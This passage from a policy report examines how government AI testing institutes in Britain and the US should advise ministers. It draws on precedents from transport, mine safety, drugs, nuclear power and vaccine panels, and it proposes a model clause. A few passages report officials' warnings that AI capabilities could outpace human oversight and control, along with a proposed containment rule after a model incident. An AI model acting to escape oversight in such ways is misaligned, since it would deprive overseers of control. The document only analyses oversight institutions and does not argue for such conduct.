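Coal mining shows how much a duty to answer would have helped. A 1977 law gives the mine safety regulator 60 days to propose the rule that NIOSH recommends, refer it to an advisory committee, or publish its reasons for doing neither. In 1995 NIOSH recommended halving the limit for coal dust, from 2 milligrams per cubic meter to 1. The regulator convened a committee the next year and lowered the limit to 1.5 milligrams in 2014. Nineteen years is better than 42, but a duty to answer doesn't produce a quick decision when the regulator can meet it by referring the recommendation to a committee.

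NIOSH's place in another department also left it exposed to that department's cuts. In April 2025 the health department sent layoff notices to nearly 900 NIOSH employees, most of its staff. It brought back about 300 the following month and withdrew the remaining notices in January 2026. In the meantime, respirator approvals and the screening of coal miners for lung disease stopped or slowed, and a federal judge ordered the government to restore the miners' program. The mine regulator, in the Labor Department, postponed enforcement of its new silica limit for coal mines by four months, citing the upheaval at NIOSH as one reason.

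An AI safety institute whose tests inform rules made by another body would run the same risk. Whoever sets its budget may not care much about the rules, and the regulator, which does care, has no say in the budget.

### Separate units: drug reviewers and the reactor committee

The FDA both assesses drugs and decides whether to approve them. Reviewers in medicine, statistics and other fields each write and sign an assessment, and a more senior official makes the decision. The process is fast by government standards. The agency aims to finish a standard review of a new drug within ten months of accepting the application, and a priority review within six.

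The case of eteplirsen, a muscular dystrophy drug, shows how the arrangement works when officials disagree. The FDA's reviewers and its advisory committee thought the company had not shown that the drug worked. Janet Woodcock, who ran the drug center, approved it anyway. Ellis Unger, a senior official on the review side, appealed to the commissioner, who let Woodcock's decision stand. The agency published the reviewers' assessments alongside Woodcock's reasons, so anyone can see who made which judgment. If one official had both written the assessment and made the decision, readers could not have compared the two.

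The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has both staff reviewers and a panel of outside experts required by law, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. In 1956 the committee's predecessor reported that nobody knew enough to be sure that a reactor planned near Detroit could run without danger to the public. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, granted the construction permit and at first kept the report from the public. In response, Congress made the committee permanent in 1957, told it to review every application to build or run a power reactor, and required its reports to be public. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and gave promotion and regulation to different agencies.

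The president could not abolish the committee or cancel its duty to review each application, because both are in the law, but he could make the reviews less thorough. An executive order of May 2025 directed the commission to cut the committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum and to limit its licensing reviews to issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy." A mandate for AI evaluators that lists only which models they must test would leave the same gap. It would also need to set the depth of testing, for example by requiring a minimum period of access or number of staff.

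Separate units fit Britain's present organization best. AISI tests models, and the AI Taskforce runs overall strategy. However, the Atomic Energy Commission's history is a warning for testers who share a department with the officials promoting AI.

### One person in both posts

For a year, one person in Britain both advised the prime minister on AI and helped to run the government's AI testing. Jade Leung, the prime minister's new AI adviser in August 2025, remained chief technology officer of AISI. According to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), she would split her time between Downing Street and AISI and, as adviser, would report to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

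The stated purpose was to help Britain "unlock the benefits and prepare for the impacts" of AI. The announcement gave no reason for leaving her in her post at AISI, but doing so meant the prime minister could ask someone who knew what the tests had found and learn within minutes how far to trust the results. The Red Book committee wanted this kind of direct contact, and no other arrangement provides more of it.

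The most serious of three objections is that the adviser's brief covered growth as well as safety. The Cabinet Office reported that when the adviser stepped down, the AI minister thanked her for an AI deal with Ukraine and for setting up AI Growth Zones across the country. So an official who helped to run the tests of AI companies' models also worked on attracting AI investment. Nothing suggests that this softened a test result, but a reader could not rule it out, and the announcement included no rule about which advice she should leave to others.

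The reporting lines were awkward too. As chief technology officer, Leung reported to AISI's director, but as adviser she spoke to the prime minister directly. If she and the director had disagreed about a model, the prime minister might have heard only her view and taken it for the institute's. The arrangement was also fragile because it depended on one person's circumstances. When Leung gave up both full-time posts for personal reasons at the end of September 2026, AISI lost its chief technology officer and the prime minister lost his adviser at the same time. The government said it would appoint a new adviser in due course.

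Leung became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. She still connects AISI and the taskforce, but her taskforce title covers only security, and the announcement describes her task as strategic advice. That removes most of the first objection, but it does not fully settle whether she gives her own view or AISI's when the taskforce asks about a model.

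Other senior people have moved between the jobs rather than holding both. AISI's founding director, Oliver Ilott, became interim head of AI policy in its parent department in August 2025, with both "AI opportunities" and AISI among his responsibilities, according to his official UK government biography, *Ollie Ilott*. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported that Henry de Zoete, who had long advised the government on technology and helped to set up AISI, became its director in August 2026. He replaced an interim director who went back to the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Moves like these spread understanding of the tests through the government without anyone having to do both jobs at once. De Zoete's years as an adviser may also partly explain why he so readily wrote AISI's November letter to the prime minister.

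### A right to advise: the AI Security and Innovation Act

American lawmakers have proposed versions of nearly all these structures for the Commerce Department's center. Representative Obernolte's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would keep the center in NIST and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The center would have no regulatory power, and its listed duties would be mostly evaluation and standards.

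The important change is in a short paragraph on working with other agencies. The White House would have to include the center's director in any interagency process it convenes on AI policy. The director could also send "assessments and recommendations" straight to the White House science office and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. The center would gain a right to advise, which its present duties don't include, and a seat in the kind of meeting that decided what to do about Mythos. The director would have better access than the NTSB but a weaker claim to a reply, because nobody would have to answer the recommendations.

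Another clause may work against that paragraph. To encourage developers to cooperate, the bill bars federal, state and local governments from regulating developers' related activity using information the developers give the center. On a plain reading, the director could advise the National Security Council to restrict a model, but the agency that had to impose the restriction could not rely on the evidence behind the advice. Transport law has a narrower protection that would do less harm. It keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which helps persuade airlines and manufacturers to talk, but regulators can still act on the board's findings.

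The bill's budget and hiring cap also limit the choice of structure. The Commerce Secretary would have $20 million a year and could hire up to 15 technical experts at salaries as high as the vice president's, which is a little under $300,000. Fifteen such salaries would take less than a quarter of the money, so the number of posts is the tighter limit. A separate advisory unit of five would use a third of the posts. Obernolte proposed lifting the cap and raising the budget to $100 million, but withdrew both amendments. Roll Call reported that he did so because nobody yet knew the right figures.

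The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, 2026, but it still had to pass the full House and the Senate. If enacted, it would expire after five years.

Representative Ted Lieu's *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a broader Democratic bill from April, would also keep the center in NIST. The center could give other agencies only "input and support" on managing AI risk and would have no seat at the White House. Unlike Obernolte's bill, Lieu's has a scientific-integrity clause that would let staff and outsiders report violations anonymously.

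### Moving the center

Obernolte's bill would allow the Commerce Secretary to study whether the center should leave NIST, either to join another part of the department or to become a separate agency within the department. The bill's text makes this study optional, although Transformer describes the bill as calling for it.

The Great American AI Act, the broader draft that Obernolte wrote with Trahan, would have gone further. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, it would have set up the center directly under the Commerce Secretary, with $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 and the power to charge fees. The center would have evaluated models, written voluntary standards and licensed private auditors, which would have made it close to a regulator. Companies that now hand over models by agreement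 would have dealt with the body that licensed their auditors.

The draft never became a bill. Transformer reported that the draft had lost most Democrats' support because it would override state AI laws, and that its sponsors were trying to pass it in pieces.

Some members of the House Science Committee have considered moving the center out of Commerce to the Energy, War or State Department. They reason that the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which could conflict with finding fault in American products. The Energy Department has national security laboratories and an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing, so it could probably run larger tests. But each of these departments wants something from AI. The War Department is a customer, and the State Department would have to defend the results to allies. A move would replace one conflict of interest with another and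 disrupt the center's work for months.

The White House has meanwhile brought the center closer to itself without a new law. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, describes a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials there, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department meant that the center's leaders needed to be closer to the decisions.

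The Mythos affair showed that this is a real problem, and being closer to the White House should get the center's findings heard sooner. But the three officials would apparently work for the people who make the policy while still leading an office that has to publish credible tests of American and foreign models. Leung's double post had the same flaw, although AISI kept its own director. ABC News reported that CAISI had no permanent leader by November. A small advisory team in the White House that left the center's leaders where they were would have solved the coordination problem with less harm to the tests.

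### Licensed private auditors

On July 23, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the bill, government-licensed private firms, called independent verification organizations, would assess the biggest developers. This is the part of the Great American AI Act that has survived best, and it is the part least like British practice.

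According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), a company with revenue above $5 billion that has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years must hire a licensed verifier, who can see unredacted records at any time. If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning roughly 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage from one incident, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or 90 days on a final one, and must justify the order if the developer asks for a hearing. No federal official could restrict a frontier model over catastrophic risk in any other way, so the sudden cutoff of Mythos and Fable could not be repeated on those grounds.

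The sponsors argue that private organizations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator," according to a June explanation of the earlier draft from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* adds that a market could attract people the government can't hire. It traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Under that proposal, the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them. Fathom, a group that supports independent verification, likes that the bill doesn't write one test method into law and lets the government revoke a bad verifier's license.

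These arguments are good on speed and pay but weaker on the division of labor, because the bill asks verifiers to decide whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's "anticipated benefits outweigh" it. That is risk management in the Red Book's sense, and a private firm would do both it and the measuring, under a contract with the developer that chose the firm. The bill's sponsors evidently see the danger, since the bill would require the GAO to report every year on whether verifiers remain independent of the industry. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a stronger remedy, a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, funded by fees that companies opt into.

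The market would also draw on the same few specialists as everyone else. The Foundation for American Innovation's list of likely recruits includes experts from the world's AI safety institutes, who would presumably earn more for similar work.

Government testers hardly appear in the scheme. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, license the verifiers and receive their reports. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates this official in a single line of its definitions, provides no budget or special hiring powers, and never mentions CAISI. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write most of the regulations. The post predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office," which seems right unless Congress adds to the text. If Congress also passed Obernolte's other bill, that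 bill's ban on using developers' information to regulate them might stop CAISI from giving the Under Secretary that information for use in a rule.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Representative Scott Peters, a supporter, said he had backed the earlier draft so that a better bill could come out of it (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for the committee to take up the bill in September, with new language on containing models after the Hugging Face incident (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Any of these bills that has not become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced.

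### The options compared

The choice should probably depend first on the institute's size and only then on principle. AISI could spare a handful of its technical staff for a separate advisory unit and have its testers sign their own findings, as FDA reviewers do. CAISSI is much smaller and would give up a large part of its testing to do the same. It would do better to let testers advise directly, under written rules, and to ask Congress for a right to a reply, which would take almost no resources. A body like the NTSB makes sense for investigating accidents, whatever a country does about testing.

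| Option | Speed | Influence | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate body with a right to a reply (NTSB) | A year or two for a full report, weeks for urgent advice | High when the remedy is cheap, slow when it is expensive | Strong against the regulator, weaker against the president | High, about 400 staff |
| Separate body without that right (NIOSH and OSHA) | Decades in the worst cases | Low | Strong against the regulator, weak against its own department's cuts | High, and a cut can stall the regulator too |
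| Separate units in one agency (FDA, reactor committee) | Months, usually to a deadline | High, though the agency's leaders can overrule the assessors | Good if assessments are signed and public | Moderate, a second team |
| The same people in both jobs (AISI, 2025–26) | Hours or days | Probably high, but hard to measure | Weak, and dependent on one person's conduct | Low in money, high in testers' time |
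| Licensed private auditors (FRONTIER Act) | Untried; 72 hours to refer an imminent danger | Depends on the Commerce Secretary | Good against government, doubtful against the client | Low for government, high for developers |

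## Setting rules for how experts give advice

A government that lets its experts give advice also has to tell them how to give it, whichever office they work in. The British policy paper of 2023 and the American list of duties leave this almost entirely to the people involved. Older advisory bodies have rules about who may request advice, what form it takes and what happens to a member who disagrees, and a few of those rules have been in use long enough to judge how well they work.

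### Putting the question in writing

The wording of a question can determine the answer. If a minister asks "Is this model dangerous?", an evaluator will probably mention every weakness, but may mention only the worst one if asked "Is there any reason to stop the launch?" If the minister asks by phone, nobody can tell later which question the evaluator was answering.

The home secretary commissions work from Britain's Migration Advisory Committee, a panel made up mostly of economists, by published letter. This makes it hard for ministers to claim that the committee answered a different question from the one they asked. In March 2024, when the government was trying to cut immigration, James Cleverly, then home secretary, asked the committee to review the visa that lets foreign graduates stay on and work, and gave it about nine weeks. The committee found no evidence of widespread abuse and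 recommended keeping the visa as it was. Ministers were free to reject that advice, but they kept the visa.

A nine-week process is too slow for a model that goes on sale within days. In an emergency, a minister can ask a question aloud, and the adviser can write it at the top of the reply. Experts also need permission to raise dangers that nobody has asked about, since ministers can't ask about weaknesses they haven't heard of. Experts should mark these warnings as their own idea, because readers will weigh them differently.

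### Options, conditions and recommendations

The US Congress ran the longest trial of a rule against experts recommending policies. Its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), created in 1972, wrote about 750 studies for congressional committees. Committee chairs requested the studies, and a board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans decided which requests to accept. OTA staff explained the technology, described several policy options and their likely effects, and left the choice to members of Congress.

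The political scientist Bruce Bimber, in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), argued that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) avoided making recommendations in order to survive. An expert office that serves one president gains by helping the president win arguments. The OTA served members of both parties, who voted on its budget, so any recommendation would have pleased some of them and angered others.

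Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, even though the office offered options rather than recommendations. A new Republican majority had promised to cut the legislature's own costs, and it withdrew the office's funding of about $22 million a year. On Bimber's account, the office was small and easy to cut, and although many members thought well of it, few needed it enough to fight for it. Bias was not the main complaint. This one case can't show whether making recommendations would have won the office more support or led Congress to close it sooner, but it does show that offering only options does not guarantee survival in a budget fight.

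Ministers said the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, would make no recommendations. It follows the same rule as the UN's climate panel, which is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The chair can still offer a personal judgment under this rule if readers can tell it is the chair's own. For example, OpenAI announced unexpectedly strong results for its o3 model shortly before the January 2025 edition came out, too late for the main text. Bengio added a separate note, as chair, on what the results might mean for the pace of progress.

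Ministers then draw their own conclusions. In a letter about AISI, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, cited the 2025 edition's warning that risks may come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. He added his own judgment that Britain "cannot afford to ignore them".

An official who must decide about one model within days needs more specific advice than a review of a whole field provides. Experts can give it by stating what a government's existing goal requires, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did in 2018. The panel wrote that keeping warming to 1.5°C, with little or no overshoot, would mean cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. Governments had already named 1.5°C as a goal in the Paris Agreement, so the panel could specify the cuts without choosing the goal itself. An AI evaluator could write in the same way: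 "If the government wants no model on sale that gives a novice working instructions for a nerve agent, this one should wait until the developer has fixed two weaknesses."

Members of Parliament on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on November 18, 2026. The report lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, starting with missing definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds. The committee also wrote that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. Until ministers make those decisions, AISI's testers have to guess at a threshold or use their own.

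The AI Security Institute (AISI) already makes public recommendations to companies. In its October 2026 post *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, staff set out the practices and controls they considered "most urgently needed" during development, and added that AISI was not seeking to impose requirements. It would be strange if staff could publicly recommend actions to developers but could not recommend them to ministers.

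Advisers should follow the OTA's rule by default and set out options, including doing nothing, but they should also recommend one when the person asking wants a recommendation. Otherwise, a minister with two hours and no technical staff will choose among four options with little understanding of them. If advisers state the level of risk their recommendation assumes, a minister who would accept more or less risk can see at once that it doesn't fit.

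### Public meetings and private letters

American law has strong rules about openness, but they cover only some advisers. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which Makary's hand-picked FDA panels may have broken, covers panels with outside members. It requires advance notice, open meetings, published documents, minutes and a membership that is "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented." A federal official must attend every meeting, and the panel expires after two years unless the government renews it. Agencies can close a session to discuss classified material or trade secrets, as they would often need to for AI.

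The Act exempts panels made up entirely of federal employees, so CAISI's staff can advise the White House in private. If officials had set up a panel of university and company experts to advise on Mythos, they would probably have had to publish a notice, balance the panel's membership and justify closing its meetings to the public. Officials in a hurry therefore have a reason to ask their own staff instead.

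The US Federal Reserve provides good evidence on how openness affects experts. In 1993, its interest-rate committee agreed to publish transcripts of its meetings after a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), found that members then became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used software to sort the same transcripts by topic in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2018). They found that newer members came better prepared once they knew outsiders would read their words, but also conformed more. The researchers thought the better preparation mattered more.

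Central bankers are used to close scrutiny of what they say, and a 28-year-old tester might react to it more strongly. The evidence suggests publishing the finished advice promptly and keeping the discussion behind it private for some years. Keeping the advice itself private would let a director speak more frankly to a minister about a named company than he would in public. But it would also let the minister quote the advice selectively, and nobody outside could check the quotes against the rest.

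### Collecting judgments and recording dissent

When a director writes "we believe", a minister can't tell whether the whole staff agrees or only two people do. The FDA faced a similar problem with its advisory committees. Until 2007, members usually voted aloud, one after another. The agency worried that early votes were swaying later ones, so it switched to simultaneous voting, after which each member says how they voted and why.

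To see what the old system could do, suppose seven experts each have a 70% chance of judging a drug correctly on their own. If they vote simultaneously, the majority is right 87% of the time. Now suppose they vote in turn, and each expert follows the leading side whenever it is at least two votes ahead, reasonably assuming that two colleagues are more likely to be right than one.

| Seven experts, each right 70% of the time | Simultaneous vote | Voting in turn |
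|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 87% | 83% |
| Vote is unanimous | 8% | 58% |
| Unanimous vote is wrong | under 1% | 16% |

The majority is right nearly as often as before, but the margin becomes almost useless because in 58% of cases the first two voters agree and the other five follow. An official who sees a 7–0 vote will assume the matter is settled, but such a vote will be wrong about one time in six.

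Herding is less dramatic in real committees. In *Herd Behavior in FDA Committees* (2018), Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord studied votes from when members voted in sequence. They estimated that about half of the members were prepared to follow earlier votes against their own assessment, and that about 9% of all votes were cast this way. They had to infer members' unrecorded private assessments from a statistical model. Even so, simultaneous voting would prevent members from following earlier votes, and it takes no extra effort.

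It also lets experts keep talking to each other, which matters if Canen and Iaryczower are right that shorter discussions make recommendations much less accurate. The members of a testing team can each write down a probability before the meeting and another after it. The adviser then reports the range: "Eight of us put the chance above half, and two put it below a fifth." Ten people could do this in 15 minutes.

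The experts who disagree with the majority may be the ones who know most. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded in a classified estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. Part of the evidence was a shipment of aluminum tubes, which most of the agencies thought were for uranium centrifuges. The Energy Department, which employed the government's leading centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were probably for something else, and the classified estimate included its objection. The officials who prepared the public version wrote only that "some" specialists believed the tubes were for conventional weapons, so readers could not tell that the doubters, who turned out to be right, included the Energy Department.

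A dissent belongs in the summary, in the dissenter's own words and with a note of what they work on, because ministers read summaries and are likely to miss an objection deep in an annex.

### Advising the legislature

The OTA's staff worked for Congress, so they could answer a committee without consulting a minister. AISI's staff are civil servants, and under the Cabinet Office guidance known as the Osmotherly Rules, they give evidence to parliamentary committees on behalf of ministers and under their direction. AISI's director can explain a test result to members of Parliament, but if they ask whether he would support a law on model access, he has to give the government's answer. Kyle's letter followed the same pattern, with the minister promising to keep both Houses informed of AISI's work.

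Committees can still ask AISI for a meeting, but they may not get one soon. On September 7, 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs what was then the Business and Trade Committee, wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, to complain that the committee had waited a long time and been offered a date it could not use (Byrne, 2026). The committee had made its request in July, before de Zoete became director.

The minister's next letter to Byrne, on September 23, did not mention the matter (Narayan, 2026). He was answering a later letter about AI regulation, and he welcomed the committee's plan for a hearing on trust and AI security and looked forward to meeting Byrne in October. The quarrel doesn't seem to have turned the committee against AISI. In its November report, the committee called AISI's work "invaluable" and said that AISI's access to talent needed protecting.

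AISI's directors could write to the prime minister over a weekend, while a House of Commons committee waited from July to September for a date. An overloaded office will serve its own minister first unless its mandate sets a deadline for responding to Parliament.

### The directors' letter, sentence by sentence

The letter de Zoete and Burnikell sent to Burnham on November 29 is the clearest case so far of government testers advising at the highest level. *Burnham* (Self, 2026), a report on Politics.co.uk, has the longest quotations from it. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) adds the letter's measurements.

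| Passage, in short | Kind of claim | What would make the directors withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| The length of cyber tasks that AI completes alone was doubling every eight months, then in under five by February, and has grown faster since | Comparison | New tests |
| Companies now use AI to build their next models, with evidence that this speeds up development | Fact about the industry | Better data from the companies |
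| Current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems | Part finding, part gap in knowledge | One good study that showed they would |
| AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them | Estimate of harm | News about oversight or the pace of progress |
| Clear evidence of a sharp acceleration may appear only once it is under way | Estimate, close to advice | A reliable early warning |

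A task length that doubles every eight months grows 2.8 times in a year, and one that doubles every five months grows 5.3 times. The measurements are the only passages in the table that come straight from testing. The directors distinguished their opinions from them by putting "we believe, though remain highly uncertain" before the estimate of harm. That wording is honest but not very informative. A minister might read "could", together with "highly uncertain", as a 5% chance or a 60% chance, and would presumably act differently in each case. A numerical range from AISI's senior staff would have been more useful to him.

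None of the quoted passages contains a recommendation, though the last one in the table comes close. If proof of a dangerous acceleration will come too late, the natural conclusion is to act before there is proof. Under the test for sorting sentences, the passage belongs near the options, because a law requiring developers to report on their internal progress might give earlier warning and so make the passage untrue. An explicit option to that effect would have been more useful and easier to argue with.

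Other people soon blurred the distinctions that the directors had made. The committee hearing transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows that Burnham read out a sentence in which the directors called it "highly uncertain" how far AI would go in building AI, including whether it could do so without any human involvement. He then added, in his own words, that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months." Within hours, The Straits Times had attributed his remark to the letter, turning the directors' doubt into a finding. Anyone working from news reports would repeat the mistake. Burnham's decision to publish the whole letter that afternoon was the best protection the directors had.

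Downing Street responded quickly, announcing the four guardrails, a new cabinet committee on AI chaired by Burnham, and a plan to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. That evening Burnham (2026) sent a two-page letter, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*, to the committee that had questioned him. The only bill Downing Street mentioned was on cyber security, covering essential services, data centers and IT providers. Downing Street announced no legal duty on AI developers, although Byrne's committee had asked for several less than two weeks earlier.

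None of this answered the letter the way the US Transportation Department has to answer the NTSB. Downing Street did not say which of the directors' statements the government accepted, and the guardrails are a poor response to one of them. If nobody knows of a safety technique that will be adequate for much more capable systems, independent experts can check a developer's safeguards and report that they fall short, but that does not make the model safer. Slowing development or a crash program of safety research might help, but the guardrails commit governments to neither. In a written reply, the government would have had to explain why.

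Downing Street also didn't say whether Burnham had asked for the letter or the directors had volunteered it. The remedy he chose gives AISI more to do. There is no sign that this influenced what the directors wrote, but they would be easier to defend against that suggestion if the question, the findings and the government's answer were all in writing.

### A model clause

1. Ministers and the chairs of legislative committees may ask the institute for advice, in writing. In an emergency they may ask aloud, and the adviser writes the question at the head of the reply. Staff may warn ministers of a danger that nobody has asked about, and must mark the warning as unrequested.
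2. Staff complete and sign their findings before anyone drafts advice based on them. Findings and advice go in separate documents.
3. Advisers set out the options, including no action, with the main costs of each. They recommend one if the question asks for a recommendation, and state the level of risk that it assumes.
4. Each expert records a judgment, with a probability where possible, before discussing it with the others and again afterwards. The summary gives the range. Anyone who disagrees may add 200 words to the summary, which nobody else may edit.
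5. The minister replies in writing within 30 days, saying which findings the government accepts and what it will do about each. The institute publishes the advice and the reply together, without details that would help an attacker or reveal trade secrets.
6. The institute answers a committee's request for a meeting within ten working days and offers a date when the legislature is sitting. Staff explain the findings, and ministers answer for the policy.

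## Protecting experts from political pressure

Rules for giving advice have little effect if a government can replace the experts who follow them. Politicization means choosing, removing, instructing or silencing experts for political reasons rather than for the quality of their work. It is hard to prove because a new government has a right to new advisers and nearly always has a respectable reason for wanting them. It helps to check whether that reason would also apply to experts the government likes, and whether the replacements meet the expert body's own written qualifications.

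### Air-quality advisers, 2017–2025

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its limits on common air pollutants every five years, with advice from a seven-member Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee. Seven people can't cover everything from lung disease to atmospheric chemistry, so the agency used to add a larger panel of specialists for each pollutant.

In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, barred holders of EPA grants from its advisory committees, a ban that fell mostly on university researchers. He argued that scientists who had taken $77 million from the agency in three years could not give it independent advice. An adviser may well hesitate to offend a funder, but Pruitt applied the principle unevenly. He exempted state, local and tribal governments that held EPA grants, and he made no similar rule for scientists who worked for companies the agency regulates.

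A year later his successor, Andrew Wheeler, dismissed the 20 specialists who were helping review the limit on fine particles, the specks of soot and dust that reach deep into the lungs. He left the work to the seven-member committee. Its members wrote to him in 2019 that they needed more expertise and asked him to bring the panel back or appoint a similar one. He gave them a pool of consultants instead.

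The dismissed specialists met anyway in October 2019, hosted by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. They followed the official procedure, heard public comments and sent Wheeler a letter advising him to cut the annual limit from 12 micrograms per cubic meter to between 8 and 10. Most of the official committee preferred to keep the limit at 12, and Wheeler kept it there in 2020, but the letter put on record the advice that the official process had lost. In 2024, under President Biden, the agency chose 9, after most of a new official committee recommended the same range as the dismissed specialists.

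The specialists could carry on without the EPA because the studies they reviewed were public. AI testers could not continue most of their work this way. Anyone AISI or CAISI dismissed would lose access to unreleased models the same day, could test only open-weight models, and would still have to keep the developers' secrets.

Auditors and judges also responded to the EPA's changes, but slowly. In July 2019 the GAO reported that the files on 2018 appointments to two of the agency's main science committees lacked the staff's written reasons for preferring certain candidates. Ethics officials had also not signed off on 17 of the 74 financial disclosure forms that the auditors checked. The agency had therefore skipped steps that would have left evidence of a political motive, though the findings don't prove there was one.

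In February 2020 a federal judge in New York struck down the grant ban, and an appeals court in Washington ruled against it in April. Both courts faulted the EPA for failing to explain why it had dropped its earlier view that a grant did not disqualify an adviser. By then the ban had been in force for more than two years, and the official committee had finished its advice on fine particles two months before the first ruling. In a third ruling, which mattered more later, the appeals court in Boston rejected the government's argument that courts cannot hear a complaint that an advisory committee is unbalanced.

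In March 2021 Biden's EPA head, Michael Regan, removed all of the more than 40 members of the clean air committee and the larger Science Advisory Board, saying he wanted to restore the integrity of the agency's science. In January 2025 the new Trump administration also removed all the members, saying it was undoing politicization under Biden. Regan had the better case, since courts had found the rule that shaped the earlier committees unlawful. But he also made mass dismissal look like a normal step for a new government, which hurt his own appointees four years later.

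### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get which vaccine. Federal law makes insurers cover the vaccines it recommends at no cost to patients. Members served staggered terms, so a new health secretary would normally inherit most of them. On June 9, 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17, and his department explained that the administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority until 2028. The staggered terms were working as intended, but nothing stopped the secretary from ending all of them at once.

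Kennedy's main stated reason was that persistent conflicts of interest had turned the committee into a rubber stamp for any vaccine. But AJMC (2026) reports peer-reviewed research that found reported conflicts had declined over 25 years to historic lows through 2024. Kennedy also said he was restoring public trust, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CDC clears path for 2nd vaccine advisory panel overhaul*.

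Kennedy named the first replacements two days after the dismissals. The usual selection took about two years and included an open call for candidates, letters of recommendation, conflict-of-interest forms and a review by a steering committee. Even if Kennedy had started looking on the day he took office, his search would have taken less than four months.

The new committee made three contested changes in 2025, and the CDC adopted all of them. In June it voted against flu vaccines that contain thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative. In September it replaced the routine recommendation of COVID-19 vaccines with a decision for each patient to make with a doctor. In December it voted 8–3 to let parents decide whether a newborn gets the hepatitis B vaccine if the mother has tested negative. In January 2026 the CDC's acting director cut the number of vaccines that the agency routinely recommended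 for children from 17 to 11 without consulting the committee, even though Kennedy had chosen its members.

Medical groups sued, and in March 2026 a federal judge in Boston suspended the January schedule, 13 of Kennedy's appointments and every vote those members had taken (Murphy, 2026, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). He suspended the appointments under the Federal Advisory Committee Act's rule on balanced membership, relying on the Boston appeals court's ruling in the EPA case. ACIP's charter requires members to have expertise in vaccines or immunization, but Murphy found that at most six of the 15 members then serving had any meaningful experience with vaccines.

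The judge could rule without deciding which vaccines children need. He could compare the members' careers with the charter, and Kennedy's two-day turnaround with a written plan for choosing a balanced committee. Future plaintiffs may have less to cite, because in December 2025 the government dropped the rule requiring agencies to write such plans.

Nine months passed between the dismissals and the ruling, and the old members did not return. Government lawyers complained in June that a single judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system" (Woodward and Zorn, 2026, *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*). The administration appealed only the block on appointments and let the rest of the ruling stand.

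The appeals court heard the case on October 6. Raymond (2026) reported in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* that some of the judges doubted that Murphy had explained his power to block the 13 members, and that the chief judge said it was hard to know what harm the block was meant to address. ACIP had not met since Murphy's order. It had canceled two meetings and seemed likely to cancel a third, set for late October, so it could not issue new recommendations, including on flu shots. The administration had renewed ACIP until April 2028, but the committee still had too few members to act.

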